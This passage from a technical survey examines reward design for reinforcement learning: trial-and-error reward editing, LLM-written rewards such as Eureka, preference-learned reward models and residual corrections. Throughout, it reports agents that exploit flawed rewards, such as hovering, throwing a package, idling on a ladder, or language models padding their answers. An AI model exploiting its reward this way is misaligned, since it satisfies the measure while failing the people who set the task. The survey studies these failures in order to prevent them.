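Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested how common such problems are using Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should be hungry for as few of them as possible. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

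Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by the total number of hunger-free steps during training. When they changed only the discount factor or the learning rate (how far each update moves the agent's estimates), the ranking changed almost completely, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. In a smaller test with 107 reward functions, changing the learning algorithm gave correlations between −0.08 and 0.25. One function led to an average of 232,055 hunger-free steps out of a possible million with an algorithm called DDQN, but 107 with another called A2C. They call this overfitting, meaning that the reward function works with the algorithm its designer happened to use but fails with others. Because the totals cover all of training, a reward function that only slows learning also ranks low.

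Thirty people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, then had an hour to design a reward function for the same task. They also chose the algorithm and its settings, and each tried about four reward functions. For 53% of them, the final function did not encode the task, because in at least one layout the policy that maximized it left the agent hungry for longer than necessary. A designer who watched an agent only in an easy layout would often have missed the fault, since 83% of the functions were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners.

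Of the 22 participants who tried several functions and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 had overfitted it. The definition of overfitting is broad and covers anyone who had earlier tried a function that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms, even if the function they submitted suited their own algorithm. But some of the differences were large. One participant dropped a function that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

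Most participants (83%) chose the numbers by judging how good each situation was on its own. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best policy under this function is to stay at the water and drink forever, because that earns 0.3 per step, while walking to the food risks thirst and repeated penalties. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards add up over time. The engineer with the hovering arm made the same mistake, overlooking that repeated rewards of 0.05 eventually add up to more than a single reward of 1.

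Booth and colleagues recommend writing two versions of the reward function, one to define the task and one to train the agent. The engineer can then adjust the training version freely, like any other setting of the learning algorithm, and still judge the agent by the version that defines the task.

### Two studies of editing with a score

Engineers can edit a reward function more quickly if they can check a change without training an agent. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient makes this possible by measuring how well the reward function's ranking of behaviours matches a person's. Researchers have tested it with practitioners in two small studies.

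In the first, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of ready-made reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty. Each participant made four choices under each of three conditions. In every condition they saw the reward functions and could consult an expert's ranking of 12 runs, with videos. One condition provided only this information, another added each function's coefficient, and the last added a plot comparing the function's ranking with the expert's. A choice counted as correct if agents trained with the chosen function performed better on average across three algorithms and a range of settings.

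Participants chose correctly 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% with the coefficient and the plot. They also reported a lower mental workload. They took about half as long with the coefficient alone, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The measured time also doesn't include the time an expert would need to rank the runs.

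Because every participant worked under all three conditions, differences in skill between people can't explain the result. But the study's design favoured the coefficient. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure, which also helped decide which choices were correct, so it contained none of the mistakes a person would make. The researchers also picked reward functions that are hard to judge by eye, including ones that rate situations by their immediate appeal. Even so, three of the 11 participants made no mistakes without the coefficient.

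For the second study, in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, 11 practitioners set a reward function's weights themselves. The task was Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. Eight weights covered its distance from the pad, speed, tilt, leg contact, use of the main and side engines, crashes and safe landings. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of those pairs. After each adjustment, all participants saw the returns their weights gave to the clips, and six also saw the coefficient. The researchers trained agents only after the session, and tested each participant's final reward function with 125 landings.

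| Saw the coefficient? | Final coefficient | Landed on the pad | Adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.68 | 0% | 8 |
| No | 0.64 | 99% | 86 |
| No | 0.61 | 0% | 21 |
| No | 0.41 | 0% | 54 |
| No | 0.24 | 0% | 79 |
| Yes | 0.81 | 99% | 89 |
| Yes | 0.76 | 100% | 80 |
| Yes | 0.75 | 60% | 19 |
| Yes | 0.73 | 17% | 55 |
| Yes | 0.62 | 100% | 5 |
| Yes | 0.42 | 0% | 16 |

The average success rate was 0.63 with the coefficient, after an average of 44 adjustments, and 0.20 without it, after an average of 50. The p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.08. One person in the group without the coefficient accounted for all of its 0.20 average. If one more member of that group had found good weights, the average would have been about 0.40.

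Samples this small can reveal a large effect but can't measure its size. The coefficient is fairly likely to help, since the two studies' results agree across different tasks. The studies don't show how much it would help an experienced team on a real robot.

The individual results also show why a good coefficient isn't enough. A function with a coefficient of 0.68 never produced a landing on the pad, while one with 0.62 always did. The participant with 0.73 had rewarded only safe landings. That function ranks the clips fairly well, but it gives the agent little guidance during learning and doesn't specifically reward landing on the pad.

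### Eureka and its successors

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave the editing to a language model, GPT-4. Their system works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads the source code of a simulated environment and a short description of the task, and writes 16 reward functions as program code.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each one. A task score supplied in advance, such as the success rate, rates the policies.
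3. The system keeps the best reward function and writes a summary of its training, with the task score and the size of each reward term at several points.
4. GPT-4 reads the summary and writes 16 revised functions. It can change a constant, give a term a different formula or add a new term.

Each search lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, for a total of up to 400 training runs per task. The summary matters because a task score shows that a reward function failed but not which term caused the failure. When they reduced the summary to the task score, average performance on one set of nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

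Eureka's reward functions did better than those written by the benchmarks' experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. Eureka can also correct an existing reward function, starting from it instead of from GPT-4's first attempt. On the tasks where Ma and colleagues tried this, the corrected function did better than both the human one and the one Eureka wrote from scratch, even when the human one was poor. They suggest that people know which variables matter but are less good at combining them into a reward, which fits what happened in Hungry-Thirsty.

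Eureka has two weaknesses as a method of reward alignment. It trains every candidate with the same algorithm and settings, so its reward functions can overfit to them, just as a person's can. It also improves the reward function only to the extent that the task score reflects the intended task. To address this second problem, Ma and colleagues tried replacing the automatic summary with a person's written comments while teaching a simulated humanoid to run. Most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred the result to Eureka's original, although the humanoid ran a little more slowly.

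Later systems changed how the search works. *RF-Agent* (2026) organises candidate reward functions as a tree and uses the history of earlier attempts to decide what to try next, but it still trains a policy for each candidate. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) notes that the language model in such systems usually has to infer which incentive caused a failure. For teams of cooperating agents, it gives the model measurements of which actions the reward favours and how the reward divides credit among the agents.

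In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and revise each reward function in at most four calls. They found two common faults in first drafts. In "reward flooding", the agent can collect enough small bonuses to score well without finishing the task, as the hovering arm did. Other drafts were based on a wrong interpretation of the environment's variables. After a short training run, simple rules check for signs of a fault, such as an average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20%. If they flag a likely fault, the model revises the code. In a grid world where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time with the plain sparse reward and 97.6% with the revised one.

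Much of this gain seems to come from telling the model about common mistakes, and less from diagnosing the particular reward function. When the researchers put the same warnings and a full description of the environment into the first prompt, revision added no statistically significant benefit in any of six comparisons, after correction for multiple tests. An engineer should therefore list the known faults before asking for a first draft. The diagnostic rules also raised false alarms in simulated running and hopping, which have no clear moment of success.

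### A package that should be pushed

These systems all rely mainly on numbers from training, and two very different behaviours can produce similar numbers. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid that has to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while keeping contact. With Eureka's reward function, the humanoid threw the package to the target. The benchmark counts this as a success because it checks only where the package ends up.

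The Reward Design Agent adds visual feedback on the policy's behaviour. GPT-5, which can read images as well as text, splits the written instruction into subtasks and writes several reward functions, each a weighted sum with one term per subtask. The system trains a policy on each function and records videos of it. GPT-5 scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains the score. The system keeps the function with the best average score, and GPT-5 rewrites the subtask most responsible for the bad behaviour and then the reward code. The system repeats this process for five rounds.

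In one round of the package task, the humanoid pushed the box by leaning its torso against it. GPT-5 scored the hand-contact subtask 0.5 and noted that the hands touched the box only weakly. The existing code averaged the contact values of the two hands, so the humanoid could get half the contact reward with one hand, and it rewarded moving the box forward by any means. The revised code multiplies the reward for forward movement by the smaller of the two contact values, which is zero if either hand is off the box. Adding a bonus for using both hands would have been weaker, because the humanoid could have skipped the bonus and still received the reward for moving the box.

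The policy delivered the package reliably within the first two rounds, when its alignment rating was only 0.30. The rating rose to 0.68 by the end, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

Lee and colleagues tested the system against Eureka on 16 tasks, giving both the same language model and the same amount of training. The alignment rating, from 0 to 1, measures how well videos of the policy match the instruction.

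| Tasks | Measure | Reward Design Agent | Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm | Alignment rating | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| | Success rate | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 4 whole-body tasks for a humanoid | Alignment rating | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| | Success rate | 0.42 | 0.52 |

The benchmarks' hand-written rewards did worse than both the Reward Design Agent and Eureka on every measure, and on the humanoid tasks they almost always failed. On those tasks, the Reward Design Agent followed instructions better than Eureka but succeeded less often. It had particular trouble with a basketball task, where the reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from trying to throw it.

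Most of the improvement came from video analysis. On two of the tasks, adding it to a version of Eureka raised the average alignment rating from 0.35 to 0.82, and then splitting the instruction into subtasks raised the rating only to 0.84. However, the ratings came from another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, not people. Vision-language models can misjudge robot videos badly, as with the drawer that stayed shut, and GPT-4.1 may make some of the same mistakes as GPT-5. The change from throwing to pushing is obvious, but ratings by people would give a better estimate of the average improvement.

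### When to edit and when not to

Editing is usually the better choice when a reward function has a few readable terms and the fault is visible in the agent's behaviour. It needs no preference labels or demonstrations, and anyone can read the corrected function. But half the participants got the Hungry-Thirsty reward wrong even though it has only four terms, so sanity checks before training should include runs in difficult layouts. Testing again with a different algorithm can reveal overfitting. If most of the formula is right but nobody can tell which term to change, learning a correction may be easier.

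Editing becomes impractical when training is slow. With its standard settings, the Reward Design Agent needs 20 training runs for a tabletop task, totaling a billion simulated steps. That is feasible in a fast simulator but not on a physical robot. An engineer can test edits on recorded clips instead, as the Lunar Lander participants did, but still has to train an agent to find out whether the reward works.

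Editing can't fix some faults because nobody can write the needed correction as a formula. The package fix was possible because the simulator measures how firmly each hand touches the box. A robot with only a camera has no such measurement for the reward function to use. There is also no obvious formula for a natural walk or a tactful answer, although most people can say which of two walks looks more natural.

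## Fitting a reward model to people's preferences

Preference learning fits a reward model to people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind successfully used it with neural networks on video games and simulated robots. Leike and colleagues based a research programme on it the following year.

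The procedure runs in a loop:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the system picks pairs of short clips from its runs. With a language model, a pair is two answers to the same prompt.
2. A person says which of the two is better, or that they are equally good.
3. The system fits the reward model to all the labels so far.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to score well under the reward model.
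5. The system returns to step 1 and picks new pairs from what the policy now does.

In the 2017 experiments, each clip lasted one or two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to compare a pair. With 700 labels, agents on eight simulated robot tasks did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 labels. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task that had no reward function, using 900 labels that took a person less than an hour to provide.

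The first pass through the loop creates a reward model, and every later pass corrects it by updating the whole model. One could instead use the labels to train only a correction to an existing reward function.

### From labels to numbers

A label contains no number, so the fit needs an assumption about how rewards lead to labels. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If G₁ and G₂ are the returns that the reward model gives to the two clips, the probability that a person prefers the first is

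P = exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂))

With returns of 3 and 2, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is e³/(e³ + e²) = 20.1/(20.1 + 7.4), or 73%. The cross-entropy loss measures how badly this prediction fits the person's choice, and equals −ln of the probability the model gave to that choice. If the person prefers the first clip, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the person prefers the second, it is −ln 0.27 = 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss.

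The probability depends only on the difference between the returns, so returns of 103 and 102 also give 73%. Scaling the returns changes that difference, so returns of 6 and 4 give 88%. One comparison can't show how much better a clip is, but many similar comparisons can, as long as people disagree more often when the clips are close in quality. Chess ratings work the same way, since a larger gap between two players' ratings means that the stronger player wins more often.

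The labels can't show whether every step should earn a little more or a little less, because adding a constant to each step's reward changes the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount. When runs can differ in length, such a constant can change the best behaviour, as it did for the arm that earned more by waiting than by opening the door. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by making all runs the same length, though their stated reason was that the moment a run ends can reveal information about the task.

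People also sometimes choose the wrong answer by accident. Under the plain formula, one wrong label on a pair whose returns differ by 10 adds 10 to the loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of either answer then never falls below 5%, so no single label can add more than about 3 to the loss.

### Comparisons that miss what the agent does later

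In early comparisons, people judge the aimless behaviour of an untrained agent. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that nobody has judged, where the reward model's output is little better than a guess. The model overestimates the reward in some of these situations, and reinforcement learning steers the agent towards them.

The last step of the loop realigns the reward model because the new pairs come from the situations that the agent now seeks out, so people label the cases where the model's errors currently affect behaviour. If the agent behaves badly in those situations, people prefer the alternatives, the next fit lowers the reward for the bad behaviour, and further training moves the agent away from it.

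Christiano and colleagues tested whether labels need to be collected throughout training by collecting them all at the start instead, and the agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned not to lose points but never learned to score, and played the same volley over and over. Leike and colleagues describe a related experiment on an Atari game, in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The agent's score under the reward model rose while its actual game score collapsed.

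A larger set of early labels may not be enough. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a fixed dataset limits learning to what its comparisons cover. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that training may miss the best policy even with unlimited labels on the original policy's outputs. A reward model that can't represent people's preferences exactly fits them best in the situations its data covers, and less accurately in the new situations the policy reaches as it changes.

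A recent test of refitting used expert demonstrations instead of preference labels. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) trained a small classifier to tell expert answers from a language model's own, using eight features such as helpfulness and length. The classifier's score served as the reward, and it favoured long answers. With the classifier frozen, the model's average answer grew from 574 tokens (word pieces) to 1,480, although the expert answers averaged 532. When the researchers kept refitting the classifier to the model's recent answers, the average stayed near 648. A separate language model, used as a judge, preferred the model trained with the refitted classifier to the original in 85.8% of decided comparisons, compared with 58.1% for the model trained with the frozen classifier.

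When length was not one of the features, the two versions did about equally well, at 84.6% and 83.7%. So nearly all the benefit of refitting came from closing one loophole, which an engineer could also have closed by deleting the length feature. Refitting is more useful when nobody knows the loophole in advance.

In this loop, people can label bad behavior only after the agent has done it. For outcomes that must never happen, Leike and colleagues suggest also asking people about situations the agent has not yet reached. They add that realistic videos of such situations may be hard to generate and that descriptions in words may work better.

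### Refreshing the reward models of language models

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) reports that developers have collected preference data repeatedly for the Claude and LLaMA models. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a formal version in which each round adds a comparison to the dataset and refits the reward model to all of it, so earlier labels still affect the fit. The fit also favours reward models under which some policy could score very well, which leads the language model to try promising answers that nobody has judged yet.

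How often to refresh is a practical question. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared several schedules on a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters:

- The offline version collected all its comparisons from the original model and trained once.
- The periodic version collected 25,600 comparisons at a time. After each round it retrained the reward model and the policy from their starting points, using all the labels so far.
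- The online version made a small update to both after every 64 comparisons.

With the same number of labels, the periodic and online versions both did much better than the offline one. Earlier online methods, which update continuously, improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to each training signal.

Their best version also selected which answers a rater would compare. The language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model predicted which answer of each pair a rater would prefer. The system then sent the rater the pair on which the predictions varied most. For example, when a prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative, the reward model learns almost nothing from a choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." but does learn from a choice between "positive"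 and "Neutral." With fewer than 20,000 labels, this version performed as well as the offline version did with 200,000.

However, the raters were simulated by a larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, which also judged the final answers. It drew its labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, so they exactly satisfied the assumption behind the fit, which people's labels may not. The tenfold saving is probably optimistic for human raters, and the projected thousandfold saving at a million labels extrapolates far beyond the data. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tried a cruder way of choosing questions, based on disagreement among three networks, and it made the results worse on some tasks.

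Meta has repeatedly updated the reward models for a product with millions of users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the language model behind the company's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, the team sampled new conversations from users and testers, and annotators ranked the two replies in each pair by how engaging they were. The team trained new reward models on these rankings, then used those reward models to train the next chat model. It discarded pairs whose replies differed too much in length or number of emoji, so that the reward models wouldn't learn to reward those features. One reward model scored single replies and guided training, while a second compared two replies side by side. The team used both to choose which chat model to release, so a chat model that had learned to exploit the first still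 had to do well under the second.

Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long controlled tests, and one of them raised a measure of engagement depth by 19.4%. Each release also changed the training data and other parts of the process, so these tests can't isolate the effect of the new reward models. The tests also measure engagement, which is Meta's target task, and users may want something else from a conversation.

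New human labels cost money, so *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) proposes a way to update the reward model without them. During training, the method sorts the policy's current answers into good and bad by the reward model's own scores, discards the unclear cases, and trains the reward model to separate the two groups more sharply. This keeps the reward model up to date as the policy's answers change. But because no person judges those answers, the method gets no new evidence to correct mistakes that the reward model makes confidently.

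### Labels that the model can't fit

Some labels are simply wrong, and others depend on something that the reward model can't observe. Cross-entropy keeps pulling the model towards these labels however badly they fit. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* replaces it with a loss called Soft-TAC, a smooth version of the coefficient that measures how well a reward function's ranking agrees with a person's. The agreement score is the average over all pairs of

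y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

Here y is 1 if the person preferred the first clip and −1 if they preferred the second. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply. The loss is 1 minus the average score. As α grows, each pair's score approaches 1 if the rankings agree and −1 if they disagree, so the average score approaches the coefficient for data without ties.

The table compares the two losses at α = 1. The pull is the slope of the loss, which determines how strongly one label changes the difference between the two returns.

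| Return of preferred clip minus return of the other | Cross-entropy loss | Pull | Soft-TAC loss | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 0.73 | 1.76 | 0.42 |
| −5 | 5.01 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

In the last row, the label strongly contradicts the reward model. Cross-entropy has close to its maximum gradient here, while Soft-TAC has almost none. Soft-TAC's small gradient limits the effect of a wrong label, but it also slows the correction of a wrong reward model. This is a serious drawback for reward alignment, which starts from a reward known to be inaccurate. Using a small α at the start of training would reduce the risk.

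The paper proves two theorems about Soft-TAC, both in the limit as α goes to infinity. The first assumes that the labels contain no errors and that the model can represent at least one reward function that ranks every compared pair as the person did. Under these assumptions, a reward function minimises the loss if and only if it ranks every compared pair as the person did.

The second theorem allows some labels to be wrong, provided that the chance of a wrong label is below one half for every pair and that some reward function the model can represent agrees with all the correct labels. The chance of error may differ between pairs. Under these conditions, the reward function that minimises the expected loss is the same with noisy labels as with correct ones, which is not guaranteed with cross-entropy.

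Both results are limited in practice. The first covers only the compared pairs, and the second concerns the average over all possible pairs, not a finite sample. As α goes to infinity, the loss becomes a step function with no slope for training to follow, so training has to use a finite α, where neither theorem strictly applies.

The researchers compared the two losses on four tasks. Reacher is a simulated arm that reaches for a target, Hopper is a one-legged robot, and Gran Turismo 7 is a realistic racing game.

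| Task | Preference pairs | Measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Task's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 148 | Landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher | About 9,900 per annotator | Return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper | About 5,700 per annotator | Return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo 7, driving alone | 1,429 | Lap time in seconds (lower is better) | 270.7 | 277.7 | 276.0 |

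Only the Gran Turismo difference is statistically significant, although Reacher comes close (p = 0.055). On the first three tasks, both losses performed much worse than the task's own reward.

In Gran Turismo, the fit adjusted only the reward function's weight on progress along the track. Cross-entropy settled on a weight of 0.5, because the gradients from the pairs it misranked cancelled those from the pairs it ranked correctly. Soft-TAC gave the misranked pairs little influence and reached 7.0. This is good evidence that Soft-TAC copes with labels that a simple reward model can't explain, but little evidence about how it copes with careless annotators, because the labels came from lap times rather than people.

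The researchers also used 118 pairs to teach agents aggressive and timid styles of racing against 19 opponents. The aggressive Soft-TAC agents left the track significantly more often than the aggressive cross-entropy agents, but did not finish in significantly better positions. The timid Soft-TAC agents looked more cautious than the timid cross-entropy ones, but none of those differences were statistically significant.

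Soft-TAC is worth trying when many labels seem impossible to fit. However, the comparison used plain cross-entropy, without the allowance for random answers that Christiano and colleagues added in 2017. That allowance also reduces the influence of badly fitting labels, so it may provide some of the same benefit.

### Labels that look ahead

The Bradley-Terry formula, as used so far, assumes that people judge a clip by the reward received during it. They may also consider the state the agent is in when the clip ends.

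Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, and two clips start five steps away. In one clip the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a return of −2, so the formula predicts that people will choose each one half the time, but almost everyone would choose the clip where the agent moves towards the goal. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) introduced a different assumption, the regret model of preferences, and *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) uses a similar pair of clips to argue for it.

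The regret of a clip is how much the agent lost by acting as it did instead of acting optimally. Without randomness, it is

regret = V*(start) − (rewards during the clip + V*(end))

where V* is the best return available from a state. The first clip starts at −5 and ends at −3, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends at −7, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If the Bradley-Terry formula uses the negative of the regret in place of the return, it predicts a 98% preference for the first clip.

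The 2022 paper found that the regret model predicted people's actual choices better than summed reward did, and that reward functions fitted with it led to better performance. It left tests with deep learning to later work. Fitting the regret model also takes a lot of computation, because V* depends on the reward function, so the system has to work out the best behaviour again each time the fit changes the reward.

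One alternative is to compare only pairs of runs that start in the same state and continue until the task ends. If the environment also has no randomness, the two assumptions make the same predictions, because no reward remains to be earned after either run. Another alternative is to change how people label the comparisons. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies ways to bring people's judgements closer to whichever assumption is used to fit the reward model.

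If people judge by regret but the engineer assumes they judge by summed reward, the fit tends towards a reward function that scores each action by its optimal advantage. The advantage is the reward for the action, plus the discounted V* of the next state, minus the V* of the current state. This is potential-based shaping with V* as the potential, so it leaves the best policy unchanged. In practice the fit is approximate, and agents trained on approximate advantages did poorly in tasks that end. If an error makes some repeatable action worth slightly more than zero, an agent could earn more by repeating it than by finishing the task.

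### When the means become the end

The damage is greater if the reward model learns the value of a state without subtracting the value of the state before it. The agent then gains by reaching a promising state and loses nothing by staying there. Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy analyse this error with a three-state example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*.

The agent starts in a waiting state with a reward of 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and enters a means state with a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move to a goal state with a large reward M, after which it returns to the waiting state. The person wants the highest average reward per step.

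If ε = 1/15 and M = 20, an agent that always moves on spends an average of 15 steps per cycle waiting, plus one step at the means and one at the goal. It earns 19 points in these 17 steps, or about 1.12 per step. An agent that stays at the means earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

The means state has a high value despite its negative reward, because the goal is one step away. The table shows what happens when a learned reward includes some of this value, with the value of waiting set to 0.

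| | True reward | 85% reward, 15% value | Value only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 1.7 | 16.8 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.8 | 18.9 |
| Average per step, always moving on | 1.12 | 1.26 | 2.1 |
| Average per step, staying at the means | −1 | 1.7 | 16.8 |

With 15% value in the mix, the goal still has by far the highest reward, but the agent can collect it only once every 17 steps. It can collect 1.7 on every step at the means, so it stays there. The best policy switches to staying at the means when the share of value reaches about 13%. If the goal is worth 200 and the chance of leaving the waiting state is 1 in 100, a share of 1.5% is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example, however small the share of value, the best policy under the learned reward earns −1 per step once M is large enough and ε is small enough.

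They also prove that ordinary preference learning can produce the error. Suppose people compare single steps from the same state and choose according to the reward received plus the value of the state reached. Both steps have the same starting reward, so only the values differ. A model that assumes people compare summed reward can match these choices only if the rewards it gives the two end states differ by exactly as much as their values. If the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, as in the last column of the table. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

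The proofs about bad policies cover only this example, and Marklund and colleagues expect real reward models will rarely be an exact mixture of reward and value. But they point to a similar failure in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the agent must cross a ladder to get a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely.

The same tendency can also help. In the 2017 experiments, agents trained with 1,400 simulated labels did slightly better on the robot tasks than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward made learning easier by giving credit for behaviour that usually comes before success. The danger is greatest in environments where the agent can remain in a promising state indefinitely but can reach the goal only rarely, or only once.

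More labels of the same kind don't remove the error, because the proof already assumes unlimited comparisons. They may help indirectly, since someone who keeps seeing the agent hang from the ladder may stop expecting it to fetch the key, and then rate the top rung lower. Comparing complete runs is more dependable when they are short enough to watch. For longer tasks, Marklund and Van Roy proposed in 2024 fitting the reward model together with a value model, which accounts for the part of each choice that comes from expected future rewards. For long conversations and agents whose actions have delayed consequences, Asghari and colleagues suggest combining this approach with their own method.

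## Keeping the existing reward and learning a correction to it

A reward model fitted from scratch has to learn the whole task from people's labels, even if someone has already written a reward function that is mostly right. The alternative is to leave the existing reward function as it is and learn only what to add to it:

corrected reward = existing reward + learned correction

The correction is a function, usually a neural network, that adds a positive or negative number to the existing reward at each step. In principle it can turn any reward function into any other, because it only has to equal the difference between them. It is usually trained with the same Bradley-Terry loss as a full reward model, using the corrected returns.

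The arm hovered by the door handle because each step there earned 0.05. A correction of −0.05 for each of those steps solves the problem, because hovering is then worth nothing and opening the door at step 50 still has a return of about 0.61. The labels only need to show that hovering is bad, whereas learning a reward from scratch would also require labels showing that opening the door is good.

The existing reward can also reduce the number of labels needed by improving the agent's early behaviour. When people compare two robot arms that are both flailing, their choice reveals little about the task. Their labels are more informative if the arms already move towards the handle.

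Both savings disappear if the existing reward is wrong nearly everywhere, because the correction is then as complicated as a full reward model and also has to cancel the old errors.

### A small correction that takes the old reward as an input

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, designed an additive correction for training robots. The reward for taking action a in state s is

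R(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + c(s, a, r₀(s, a))

Here r₀ is the existing reward, which never changes, and c is the correction. The network's last layer is a tanh function, which keeps c between −1 and 1. This limit replaces a penalty on large corrections. Such a penalty would follow from assuming that the true reward is probably close to r₀.

The limit makes some errors too large to correct. Suppose the existing reward gives 3 for a step of driving in circles and 0 for a step of real progress. The largest possible corrections change these to 2 and 1, so circling still scores higher. To make this less likely, the method divides the existing reward by its standard deviation whenever that is above 1. A rare but very large error may still be too large to correct after the division, because it has little effect on the standard deviation.

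Since the network receives the old reward as an input, it can learn patterns in the old reward's mistakes. Cao and colleagues tested an extreme case by reversing the sign of a handwritten reward, so that it penalised progress. In a task where a simulated arm presses a button, the corrected reward still led to 100% success, because the network learned that low values of the old reward went with preferred behaviour. In a door-unlocking task, the network also overcame the reversed reward, but the agent learned more slowly than one with no existing reward.

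#### Three kinds of starting reward

Cao and colleagues tried starting rewards from three sources:

- **Handwritten formulas.** For most arm tasks, the formula penalises the distance from the hand to the object and from the object to its target. For walking robots, it only rewards an upright torso.
- **A language model.** GPT-5 read a short task description and the simulator's source code, then wrote a reward function. The researchers kept the draft that ran best out of five and didn't revise it.
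- **Demonstrations.** A standard imitation method learned a reward from 50 demonstrations on each task that the agent observed through positions and speeds, and from more on tasks with camera images.

These rewards had different weaknesses. GPT-5's reward for a two-legged walker is the sum of up to 1 point for speed and up to 1 point for posture and height, so a robot that stands still gets half of the maximum. The benchmark's own reward multiplies posture by speed in a way that gives the same robot only a sixth of the maximum. So the correction to GPT-5's reward had to cancel an incentive to stand still before it could encourage walking. GPT-5's rewards worked best on the arm tasks that didn't use images, but on the walking tasks they led to slower learning than the handwritten rewards. The rewards from demonstrations gave little guidance in situations that the demonstrations didn't cover.

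#### How much the correction helped

The main experiments covered six simulated arm tasks, two of them using camera images, and two simulated walking tasks, each with ten seeds (independent repetitions). Cao and colleagues compared their method with PEBBLE, an established method that learns the whole reward from preferences. A program generated the preference labels from each task's true reward. The corrected rewards outperformed PEBBLE with all three kinds of starting reward.

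In the button-pressing and door-unlocking tests, agents trained only on the existing rewards succeeded at most 60% of the time, while those trained on the corrected rewards reached 100%. On the image tasks, the handwritten and GPT-5 rewards couldn't use the object's current position, and agents trained on them alone almost never succeeded.

The advantage over PEBBLE was greater when labels were scarce. The usual schedule for the arm provided 50 labels every 5,000 steps. When Cao and colleagues provided only 5 labels at a time, or waited 20,000 steps between batches, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%. With a handwritten or GPT-5 starting reward, the success rate stayed at 85% or higher.

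Starting rewards also helped when some labels were wrong. The table shows success rates on the button task when the program reversed a fixed share of its labels. In this test, the researchers added their correction to MRN, another preference-learning method.

| Starting reward | 10% of labels wrong | 15% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None (MRN alone) | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Handwritten | 98.8% | 46.0% |
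| GPT-5 | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Demonstrations | 46.5% | 28.8% |

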